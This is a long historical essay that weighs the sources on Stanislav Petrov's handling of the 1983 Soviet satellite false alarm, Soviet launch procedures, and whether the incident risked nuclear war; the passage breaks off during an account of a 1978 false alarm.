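# Stanislav Petrov and the 1983 Soviet False Alarm: Did One Man Prevent a Nuclear War?

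## What happened at Serpukhov-15 on 26 September 1983?

Stanislav Petrov (1939–2017) was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, which ran the country's missile-warning network. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre south of Moscow, when its computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. No missile had left the ground. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and nothing further happened that night. The public did not learn of the incident for about ten years, after which journalists and film-makers made Petrov famous as the man who saved the world.

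The title question refers to the account in which Petrov's decision alone prevented a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, rejects that account because he thinks no single report from Serpukhov-15 would have led to a Soviet launch. Others, including the American nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, held that the danger was grave. The dispute is over what would have happened if Petrov had reported something else, and the answer depends partly on details of that night on which the sources disagree.

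### Early warning and Oko

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and command centres that detect and report a missile attack, mainly to gain time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, and a radar on the ground cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the radars around the Soviet Union might have given its leaders 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that detected the launch itself could extend this to perhaps 30 minutes.

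Early warning can also expose a mistake. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes an American false alarm that began when someone loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado. American leaders discovered the error when they looked at the raw data from their warning satellites, which showed no launches. At Serpukhov-15 the satellites caused the error, so the check had to come from somewhere else.

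Oko, Russian for "eye", was the satellite part of the Soviet early-warning system. Engineers had worked on it since the early 1970s, and the military accepted it for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working satellites in September 1983. They took turns watching the American missile fields from highly elliptical orbits, on which a satellite spends hours near its farthest point from the earth. Their infrared sensors picked up the heat of rocket exhaust. Computers automatically classified the signal as a launch or as nothing of interest, and operators could also look at a visual picture from the satellite.

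Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were unusually bad that autumn. In March President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later that month he announced a programme to build weapons in space against incoming missiles. On 1 September Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard (Korducki 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The United States was also preparing to station new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20 missile.

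### The alarm and the telephone call

Petrov was an engineer by temperament and by job. As deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, which dealt with the warning software, he knew the program's weaknesses from his own work. He also served as shift commander about twice a month, and he was on duty that night.

A siren went off and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the detection the "highest" level of reliability, Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview he gave thirty years later. For a few seconds he just sat there. About a minute afterwards the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the warning on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike". (Podvig puts a few minutes between the single launch and the larger alarm.)

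The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the operators who looked at the visual picture saw no sign of a launch. Petrov then telephoned the command centre of the early-warning army, one level up, and reported that he judged the alarm to be false.

Podvig's reconstruction puts the events in that order, but Petrov's own accounts are less tidy. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he rang his command two minutes after the alarm. In his fullest account, he called after the first launch signal, without waiting for an equipment check that would have taken ten minutes, and was still holding the receiver when the system reported the other four missiles. If so, he gave his judgement in his first report, before most of the evidence was in, and the completed check and further alarms only tested it.

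Petrov then had to wait. He told the BBC that he did not know he had been right until 23 minutes had passed and no warhead had landed.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the computer are fairly consistent across accounts. He most often cited the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American attack meant to destroy the Soviet forces before they could respond, and five missiles could not do that. He also knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. Podvig adds that Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, despite the tension that year. The strength of the signal also bothered him, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer announced it, and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all under the circumstances.

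Accounts differ on his last reason, the lack of confirmation. In Podvig's account, the missing confirmation was visual. In an Associated Press interview, published in 2015 as The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, ground radars could not confirm a launch. But the radars would have detected a real missile only well into its flight, so the lack of a radar detection could have reassured Petrov after a quarter of an hour but would have meant almost nothing in the first two minutes. If he rang as early as he said, the lack of visual confirmation more likely influenced him, along with the small number of missiles.

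Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 in both interviews, and he told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure it was false. He therefore sounded much more certain in his report to his superiors than he was.

### Who else knew

Many retellings say Petrov decided not to report the alarm at all. The BBC's article says early on that he decided "not to report them to his superiors", but later says he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. The mistake comes from treating the computer's alarm and the duty officer's opinion of it as one message, when Petrov controlled only the opinion.

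According to Podvig, the alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army and appears to have gone from there up the whole chain to the General Staff, the top Soviet military command. Petrov's assessment followed the same route. Podvig was more cautious in 2000, when he wrote with Forden and Postol that automatic transmission to the General Staff was possible, because Petrov seemed to remember the General Staff calling him for more information. This recollection is decent evidence, since officers there would have had little reason to ring a satellite control room in the middle of the night unless something had already shown up on their own screens.

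*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list published by the defence-information site GlobalSecurity, also reports that Oko sent launch data to the early-warning system's command post, but it reports that the false warning stopped there, before reaching the command posts that the system was supposed to alert. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, wrote in *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by PIR Center, a Russian think tank on nuclear policy, that the satellites were still in pilot operation and not yet part of the control loop. His account is hard to reconcile with the formal acceptance of December 1982 and with the statement by Forden and colleagues that the Soviets had brought the satellites into their strategic command system in 1983, though a system can be formally in service while still being tested.

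General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence troops in 1983, told a journalist that Petrov quickly analysed the situation and did not send the false information to the warning system's command post. Pozdeev (2019) reprints the conversation in *Zona otvetstvennosti* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a commemorative volume on the general. Taken literally, Votintsev's account contradicts both Podvig and the GlobalSecurity list, but he may have meant only that Petrov refused to endorse the alarm as genuine, which everyone accepts.

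So the alarm very probably left Serpukhov-15 automatically, and it probably reached the General Staff, though that is less certain. In all of these versions, Petrov hid nothing and telephoned his superiors to tell them what he thought.

### Sunlight and software

Why did the computers see missiles? The best-known explanation comes from Forden and colleagues, who worked it out from the geometry of the orbit.

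The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above a dark northern Europe. From there it looked across the Arctic towards the United States, which appeared as a thin line at the edge of the Earth's disc. The designers had chosen this grazing view because sunlight reflected off the ground or clouds at such a shallow angle passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of the infrared. This should have kept the natural background dim, so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out.

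High clouds could defeat this arrangement because sunlight reflected from their tops crosses less atmosphere, so less of it is absorbed. This usually matters little, since clouds scatter sunlight in every direction and only a little reaches any one observer. But the autumn equinox had been only days before, and at that time of year the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated beam into the sensor. When the alarm sounded, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have met the sun. As one patch of cloud after another caught the light, the computer counted one launch, then two, and eventually five.

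Forden and colleagues called the cloud a "guess", wrote of their "speculations", and cited no weather record for Malmstrom on that day. Their one piece of circumstantial support was that the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite the following year, in geostationary orbit above the eastern Atlantic. With two very different viewing angles on the same missile fields, at least one would be free of reflections at any moment. One would expect this remedy from engineers who had reached the same diagnosis. Later retellings usually leave out the hedges and report the clouds as a finding.

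The Soviet military held its own high-level inquiry. According to Votintsev's account in Pozdeev's book, Colonel General Valentin Varennikov, first deputy chief of the General Staff, chaired the commission. His two deputies were Votintsev and Anatoly Savin, the chief designer of the satellite system. According to Podvig's summary, the commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. Votintsev blamed an unfinished computer program and mentioned the "terminator", the line between day and night on the earth's surface.

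These explanations are mostly compatible. Unusual light entered the sensor, and a program that should have rejected it did not. However, Votintsev also spoke of "increased solar activity", which normally refers to flares and sunspots, not reflections from cloud. He may have been speaking loosely. The commission's report would settle the matter, but only second-hand descriptions of it are in circulation.

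The commission that judged Oko's failure included both the man who had designed the system and the man whose troops operated it. Votintsev remembered a tense meeting at which Varennikov reported to the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. Ustinov spoke harshly to the General Staff's leaders but accepted the report without punishing anyone.

This background makes Petrov's treatment easier to understand. He recalled that Votintsev praised him at first and promised a reward. He never received one, and a few days later he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat, since human error was easier to admit than a flawed system rushed into service. The Associated Press gave a milder explanation, that rewarding him would have drawn attention to the satellites' failure. No document confirms either motive.

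### The state of the sources

There are almost no public documents about that night. Podvig describes the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. For this incident, the sources are Petrov's own interviews, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), for which Hoffman interviewed Petrov, and Votintsev's recollections. Podvig's reconstruction of what happened in the control room relies heavily on Hoffman, and so indirectly on Petrov. Several books that agree with one another may therefore all depend on Petrov's account.

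PIR Center's article, which is hostile to the whole legend, lists inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews. Sometimes he said that the rules forbade him to use what the visual operators told him, and sometimes that their report helped him decide. He described a red button at the control point with no wires attached, but Lata replied that Serpukhov-15 had never had a button. He also gave different reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's illness and the logbook. These inconsistencies are real, and the one about the visual operators concerns the decision itself. The article's own explanation for his departure is no better. It says the army discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission, but he left in 1984, about nine years before the story reached the press.

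The core of the story is secure because Petrov's superior Votintsev independently corroborated it. Votintsev, who had no obvious wish to advertise the failure of his own system, described a false report of a mass launch, a duty officer named Petrov who recognised it as false, and a high-level inquiry. The minute-by-minute sequence and Petrov's state of mind come only from Petrov's own account.

Some smaller contradictions are easier to resolve. Many accounts date Votintsev's memoirs to 1998, but they appeared in a Russian military-history journal in 1993. Forden and colleagues gave the number of satellites as nine, but seven is a better figure, if only because Podvig, who co-wrote that article, now uses it. Popular versions often put the clouds above North Dakota, but the geometrical argument points to Malmstrom, in Montana. Korducki writes that Petrov started his shift on the evening of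 26 September, but an alarm after midnight would then have fallen on the 27th, so he must have started on the evening of the 25th.

Petrov and nearly everyone else date the false alarm to September, but Votintsev, in the conversation that Pozdeev reprints, put it in July 1983, as does at least one semi-official Russian history. A July date would rule out the equinox explanation, because the sun is in the wrong place for it then. Votintsev most likely misremembered. He also gave 15 July 1983 as the day a new long-range radar joined the warning system, and he may have confused the two events.

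Petrov described his role more modestly than his admirers did. In the feature film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, he speaks of not wanting to be responsible for a nuclear war. But he told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and only had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He did not consider himself a hero, and told the BBC, "That was my job."

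## Could one officer's report have launched Soviet missiles?

Petrov's job was to judge the alarm and report his assessment to the next command post. On Podvig's account, he had no power to do more. A launch required decisions by several people far above him, and Soviet procedure was for them to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order.

Podvig, who trained as a physicist in Moscow and does not call himself a historian, makes the fullest statement of the argument in a 2025 working paper. His account of the launch procedure relies mainly on two insiders, so it rests more on testimony than on documents. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote a 2003 book on nuclear command and control. Gennady Khromov worked from the 1960s for the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes, and Podvig talked with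 him many times before Khromov died in 2007.

### Up the chain of command

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of the division that operated the satellites. The division belonged to the Third Early-Warning Army, whose other divisions ran the ground radars. The army's command post added its own assessment to reports and passed them to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff's command centre. Only people there, three levels above Petrov, could begin the launch procedure. The General Staff could probably raise the readiness of the forces by itself, but it needed the national command authority to go further.

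According to Podvig, the computers classified alarms by size as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Size probably determined which alarms went directly to the top of the chain of command, as the one on Petrov's shift seems to have done. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, states that a signal might skip confirmation on the way up once the signs of an attack passed a certain minimum.

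Officers at the top still had to decide whether to believe the warning. According to the chapter, they would use everything they had, including the satellite imagery. So the operators on Petrov's shift, who saw no launch, were probably not the only people who could check it. The army command post also received the radar divisions' reports, so officers one level above Petrov had a good chance of catching an error confined to the satellites, at least once the radars had had time to detect any missiles.

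### From alarm to launch order

If the General Staff's duty officer validated an alarm, he would contact the national command authority over a secure network called Kavkaz and set up a conference call. Podvig believes the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. He acknowledges that there is no reliable information on exactly who had to take part, but he is almost certain the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

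If the participants agreed, they could issue the preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet command system was physically incapable of carrying a launch order to the missiles. The preliminary command connected its links, so that an order could pass through them if one came. It launched nothing, and for that reason Podvig does not think the leaders would have needed overwhelming evidence to issue it. (The vocabulary varies. Yarynich splits this step into a "permission" and a "direct command", and uses "preliminary command" for a different order, one that raises the alert level in a crisis.)

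The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The national command authority would decide whether to issue the launch order only after that confirmation. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

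The preliminary command was a physical barrier, because no launch order could reach the missiles without it. The wait for explosions looks more like a rule. Podvig writes that the system "technically" allowed the leaders to launch on a warning from the early-warning system alone, though he thinks this would have been extremely risky for them. After a preliminary command, then, safety depended a good deal on three or so frightened men following the procedure.

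There may have been another safeguard. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could not give a launch order until the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal, which required radar confirmation of what the satellites had detected. Leaders who wanted to strike first, with no attack to detect, would have needed someone at the central command post to generate the signal manually, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. Confusingly, the chapter also uses "missile attack" for the satellites' own alarm, which could only bring the leaders onto the line. If the chapter is right about the radars, an alarm from Oko alone could not have allowed a launch, even if the leaders were determined to fire on warning. Podvig's argument does not depend on this, but it would make his conclusion considerably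 more secure.

All of this assumes that the forces started the night in their peacetime state. In a serious crisis, the supreme commander could have issued the preliminary command without waiting for an alarm, which would have removed the physical barrier to a launch before a false warning arrived. The autumn of 1983 was tense, but no account of the incident suggests that he had done so.

### Perimeter

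The weakness of a plan to wait for explosions is that the first ones might kill the people who are waiting. The Soviets therefore built reserve command posts and several independent ways of sending the launch order, including Perimeter, a system of command missiles. In flight, these missiles would broadcast the order and the authorization codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, reaching the silos directly even if every other line had failed.

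A reserve post could use its own codes only if three conditions were met. The supreme commander had to have authorized it beforehand, most likely together with the preliminary command. The post's equipment had to show that contact with the leadership was lost. Seismic and other sensors also had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Perimeter gave rise to the stories about a "Dead Hand" that would destroy America with no human involved. In the designers' original plan, Perimeter, once activated, would have fired its command missiles automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The Soviet leadership rejected this plan, partly because the stop order might not get through, and Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated in that mode. A person somewhere in the chain still had to assess the situation.

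Perimeter probably played no part in September 1983. Its missiles first appear in 1984 in the year-by-year figures for the Soviet missile force that Podvig (2008) published in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

### Khromov's handwritten notes

Podvig's own book had once described the Soviet posture differently. Its chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* described a "counterstrike" or "launch-on-warning" strike as the main option in Soviet doctrine. According to the chapter's notes, there was almost no information on the command system, and the most complete description in the open literature was a 1995 book by Bruce Blair. Much of the chapter's account of the launch procedure therefore came from Blair, who later took the opposing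 side in the argument about Petrov.

In handwritten comments on the Russian edition, Khromov objected that it took its terms from the American debate, whereas Soviet planners distinguished three kinds of strike by what had already happened when the launch order went out.

| Soviet term | English equivalent | When the launch order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| *vstrechny udar* ("meeting strike") | launch on warning | before any enemy warhead has exploded |
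| *otvetno-vstrechny udar* ("responding-meeting strike") | launch from under attack | after the first explosions, while the attack continues |
| *otvetny udar* ("responding strike") | retaliation after ride-out | after the attack is over |

The confusion came from the term *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, which writers in both languages often take to mean launch on warning. Khromov writes in a note that in such a strike some warheads have already reached their targets, and that their arrival is how the leadership establishes that an attack is real. In another note he explained that the minutes between detection and impact were for deciding and preparing, and that the launch order had to wait for the first explosions. English speakers can make the same mistake because the Pentagon uses "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning.

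This is valuable evidence from someone who took part in the decisions, but a few lines in a margin are not enough to prove the case, and Podvig did not at first treat them as enough. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he already denied that launch on warning was ever the primary Soviet option. Yet as late as 2006, in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, he wrote that both superpowers apparently thought the option worth its risks, and that making it possible in a crisis was "most certainly the primary mission" of the Russian early-warning system. He had interviewed Khromov four years earlier. His present view is firmer, and part of the reason must be that he now weighs evidence he already had differently. He has consistently held, however, that in peacetime Moscow could not and did not rely on its warning system to launch before impact.

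Other specialists describe a system that lacked most of these safeguards. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Soviet Union built its command system around launch on warning, and the General Staff held the codes and could start a missile attack without the politicians' permission.

### Why plan to wait?

A dispute about missiles explains the seemingly strange decision to build satellites and radars to detect an incoming attack and then let the warheads land.

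For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union had no detailed plan for using its long-range nuclear forces. Special units kept the warheads for the first intercontinental missiles in storage, and commanders assumed that a crisis would give them time to get ready. By the end of the decade the country had hundreds of armed missiles, but their silos were too weak to survive a nearby explosion, which made them of little use for striking second. Competing design bureaus proposed different successors, each with a matching strategy, and the dispute became so heated that it was known as the "small civil war".

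A high-level commission chose retaliation after ride-out, meaning the Soviet Union would put missiles with several warheads each into hardened silos, accept the loss of many of them, and fire the rest. The planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. They could do so because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the hardened silos. Khromov told Podvig that the command system's designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

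The Kataev papers provide a rough check on whether the Soviet Union seriously planned to ride out an attack. In 1979 about 40 per cent of the 1,398 silos were still soft. Even so, Podvig calculates that Moscow could expect about 300 missiles to survive an American first strike, more than 200 of them with multiple warheads. He argues that Soviet planners had already accepted the loss of most of the force, because the remaining missiles were enough to be sure of hitting a fairly small number of targets. Western analysts had concluded from the force's vulnerability that the Soviet Union must intend to launch its missiles early, before they could be destroyed.

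Eventually, too few Soviet missiles would be likely to survive an American attack, because the United States was introducing more accurate missiles with larger warheads. This is probably one reason the Soviet Union began to move towards launch from under attack in the early 1980s. No attacker can hit every silo at once, so a country that reacts to the first explosions can still launch some missiles, but they have to fly through the effects of nearby nuclear blasts. Soviet engineers ran nuclear tests in the late 1970s to find what would fail, identified the electronics as the weak point, and spent years redesigning guidance systems around radiation-resistant parts. According to Khromov, this programme, especially the electronics, cost as much as building the hardened silos had.

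These programmes are the best documentary evidence for Podvig's view. A government that meant to fire before any warhead landed would have had much less reason to pay for missiles that could take off during a nuclear attack, though it would still have had some, since the same hardening would help if it reacted too late. The electronics work finished around 1985 or 1986, and the R-36M2, a heavy missile built to this standard, entered service only in 1988. In September 1983 the move had begun, but most of the missiles in the silos still belonged to the older plan, and under either plan the launch order came after explosions.

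### Fifteen minutes or thirty?

Podvig also doubts that the Soviet Union could have made launch on warning work if it had wanted to, because of its geography. The United States had radars far beyond its own territory. Soviet radars stood around the edge of the country, close to the targets they protected, and so detected incoming missiles late. Podvig compared how early the United States and post-Soviet Russia, which inherited the Soviet geography, would detect a range of possible attacks. In most of them, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and have confirmation from two sources only at 15 to 17 minutes, or even 10. In that time, the leaders would have to agree by telephone and send orders to forces that were not expecting any.

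He concludes that satellites did not significantly change the time available for a decision. But *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which he co-wrote, says they extended the warning from 15 minutes to perhaps 30. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because one is about decision time and the other is about warning time.

A satellite could report an American land-based missile with a 30-minute flight time within a minute or so of launch, while radars could not detect it until about halfway through the flight. Leaders willing to fire on the satellite warning alone would gain about 15 minutes. If they wanted two independent kinds of sensor to agree before they did something irreversible, they could use that time to assemble and prepare, but would still have to decide in the last 15 minutes. Oko would add no warning if the attack began with submarines close to the Soviet coast, whose missiles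 might arrive within 15 minutes, because it watched only the missile fields in the United States.

Podvig assumes that Soviet leaders would have been cautious. This is plausible because the satellite system was new and had known faults, but calculations of missile flight times cannot establish how people would have behaved.

On this view, the Soviet leadership could use early warning to issue the preliminary command. The planners were preparing for a large attack. Podvig writes that they saw no need to deal with a small attack or an isolated launch, since enough forces would survive one to retaliate. They also expected any nuclear war to follow hours or days of tension, which would give them time to disperse mobile launchers and submarines and move the leadership into shelters. The 1983 alarm did not match these expectations, because it reported only five missiles and came on a quiet night.

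### If Petrov had confirmed the alarm

The times below assume that Petrov had reported by telephone that the launches were real. The flight and radar times follow from the figures already given. Nobody has published how long the human steps took, so those times are guesses and are deliberately short.

Suppose Petrov had called the early-warning army's command post two minutes after the alarm began and confirmed it. The alarm would already have reached the army automatically, as it actually did. The officers there would have had the computer's alarm and the duty officer's confirmation, but the satellite pictures would have shown no visible launch, and the radars could not yet have detected one.

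If they believed Petrov anyway, and the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff believed them, the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would be on the line by minute 10. If these three also believed the attack was real, they would issue the preliminary command, which would activate the links to the missiles. Podvig considers this the most consequential decision anyone could have made in the circumstances. The procedure would go no further unless there was an explosion.

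Around minute 15, real missiles would start to come into the radars' view, but none appear. This does not quite prove the alarm false, because the radar network had gaps to the north and north-west that a handful of missiles, though not hundreds, might slip through. But a handful could not disarm the Soviet Union, so its leaders would lose little by waiting for the rest of the flight.

The warheads should land between minutes 25 and 30, but the sensors register no explosions, so the condition for a launch order is not met. No reserve command post can act in the leaders' place either, since the leaders are alive and in contact and nothing has exploded. The missiles stay in their silos, and the General Staff must wind down a dangerously high state of readiness.

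For this sequence to end in a Soviet launch, something outside Petrov's control would also have had to happen. A nuclear explosion might have occurred on Soviet soil in that half hour by coincidence, or the leaders might have abandoned the procedure after the preliminary command and launched because of five reported missiles that no radar had detected.

Podvig thinks the sequence would have stopped well before that point. He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept the alarm as genuine, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. He once called it certain that someone would have recognised the error at some stage, but now calls it likely. "Likely" is the better word because the superiors' calm that night doesn't show what they would have done if Petrov had told them the alarm was real. He soon reported to them that it was false.

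## How close did the false alarm bring the world to nuclear war?

According to Podvig, Soviet procedure would have kept the alarm from leading to a launch even if Petrov had confirmed it. People who think the danger was grave mostly accept that there was a procedure, but they doubt that frightened leaders with a few minutes to decide would have followed it. Some also doubt that it required leaders to wait for explosions before launching.

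### The case for grave danger

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the US Air Force from 1972 to 1974, recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group in Washington that publishes declassified records, calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning.

Blair argued that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide. *Skepticism*, a page on the Bright Star Sound website that defends the popular account of Petrov, quotes his description of the whole Soviet system as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". His main evidence was the Korean airliner, which Soviet air defence officers had taken for a spy plane. That was an honest mistake under pressure, made by the service that also ran the warning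 satellites. However, launching nuclear missiles required the General Secretary's agreement, unlike shooting down an aircraft.

Yuri Andropov, the General Secretary in September 1983, was ill and deeply distrustful of the Americans. In 1981, as head of the KGB, he had set up Operation RYAN, named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", under which KGB officers abroad were ordered to look for signs that the United States was preparing to strike first. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, told the *Baltimore Sun* in 2003 that he never met a colleague who believed in such a strike. They all reported signs of one anyway, because they had orders to. If the General Staff had checked a satellite alarm against intelligence that autumn, it might have found alarming reports that the officers who wrote them did not believe.

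Petrov believed that another officer on that shift would have reported a real attack. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders. This was a guess that nobody can test, though he did know his colleagues. He took only about two shifts a month, so his presence that night was partly luck.

Podvig once used much stronger language about the incident. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which he co-wrote in 2000, calls it "all but disastrous". The phrase deserves little weight because it comes at the end of a tribute to Petrov, without a supporting argument. The article also acknowledges that it was unclear who had the authority to launch at the time, which is more telling.

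### How frightened was Moscow?

Historians disagree about how real Soviet fear was in 1983. Most of the argument concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It took place in November, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, so the exercise itself can't have made anyone nervous that night, though Forden and colleagues say Soviet leaders were already worried that it might be cover for an invasion. It is useful mainly as evidence of how the same leaders were thinking.

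In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that during the exercise the United States might have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, which fought for 12 years to get the report released, considers it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. The CIA had played down the danger in a 1984 review.

Simon Miles came to the opposite conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. He argues that RYAN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in 1983 and for many years afterwards. He quotes Andropov telling the head of East German state security in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Andropov does seem to have feared an accidental war. In June 1983 he warned Averell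 Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war could happen "through miscalculation". He would therefore have had some reason to ask whether a warning of five missiles was a mistake.

The Soviet witnesses disagree too. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, John Hines's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh (1995), contains his interviews with retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, remembered great tension in 1983 but said there was never a "war scare" in the General Staff. He thought the KGB exaggerated because it did not understand military affairs. Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, called the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period", when his department kept someone on duty every night.

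Danilevich's memory is more relevant because the alarm would have gone to the General Staff, although an officer may well prefer to remember his own headquarters as calm. But a decision to retaliate would also have involved Andropov and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov.

### Soviet officers who expected to fire on warning

The most serious evidence against Podvig also comes from Hines's interviews. Podvig relies on Khromov's notes for the claim that in an *otvetno-vstrechny udar* the launch order went out only after the first explosions. But Danilevich said the term meant launching on data from the early-warning system once it had detected enemy launches, and he contrasted this with a purely retaliatory strike, made after the country "already suffered hits".

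Mistranslation can't explain the difference, because Danilevich spelled out what would have happened before each kind of launch. He was also probably better placed than Khromov to know about war plans. Between 1977 and 1986 he directed the writing of the General Staff's top-secret manual on strategy, while Khromov worked for the commission that oversaw weapons programmes. Danilevich's testimony makes it hard to accept Podvig's unqualified statement, in a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), that nobody would have launched anything based on an early-warning alarm.

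Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that their main objective was to be able to launch as soon as they detected an attack. He said satellites would report a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before impact. If the leaders then took 10 minutes to decide, they would have 4 minutes left. The order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left nearly 3 minutes to spare.

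Podvig's radar times are similar. He and Korobushin disagree mainly about whether three men on a conference call could have made such a decision in the time available.

But Korobushin also said that the Soviets did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had established where the missiles were heading. Radar could not have confirmed an attack in September 1983, because there were no missiles. His interview therefore weakens Podvig's claim that the leaders would have waited for explosions, but supports the claim that they would not have fired on a satellite alarm alone.

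Russia's mission to the United Nations later made a similar point in a press release on 19 January 2006, the day of a ceremony for Petrov at the UN in New York. According to *Skepticism*, the mission said that no single person could start or prevent a nuclear war, since using nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems, including radar, satellites and intelligence reports. The statement deserves little weight by itself, because Russia had an obvious interest in assuring the world that its weapons were under safe control, and a general rule doesn't show how people would have behaved in 1983. Korobushin's remark is better evidence because he made it while explaining how quickly Soviet missiles could fire, a subject unlikely to reassure anyone.

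Major General Vladimir Dvorkin, a former director of the Strategic Rocket Forces' research institute, takes a position between Blair's and Podvig's. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) writes that both sides developed plans for launch on warning during the Cold War and probably still have them. He thinks no sensible leader would fire at once on a report of one or several missiles, and that Russian leaders would wait for radar reports before deciding. But he adds that nobody can guarantee that leaders with minutes to decide in the middle of a crisis would respond reasonably. He was writing mainly about Russia in 2015, but his points apply at least as well to 1983.

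Soviet leaders may also have had a stronger motive to fire early than Podvig allows. He argues that enough missiles would survive an American first strike that Moscow would face no pressure to "use them or lose them". But surviving missiles are useless if the launch order can't reach them. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that he had once calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The Rocket Forces' institute put the figure at 10 per cent. Kalashnikov's report led to some modernization of the command system, but he added that even by 1993 the improvements had not significantly reduced how much of its ability to retaliate the country would lose in a first strike. Generals who believed figures like these would have had good reason to launch before the warheads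 arrived.

The politicians were probably more reluctant. In a 1972 exercise, the military gave Leonid Brezhnev, then General Secretary, a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich saw Brezhnev's hand tremble, and Brezhnev asked several times for assurance that it was only an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise before he left the General Staff in 1990. Andropov would therefore have faced the decision without practice. Inexperience might have made him freeze or defer to whichever general sounded most certain.

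### What other false alarms show

Podvig describes several other Soviet and Russian incidents, and in none of them did the leadership come close to launching.

On 13 January 1978 a senior party official was visiting a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody activated the launch procedure.

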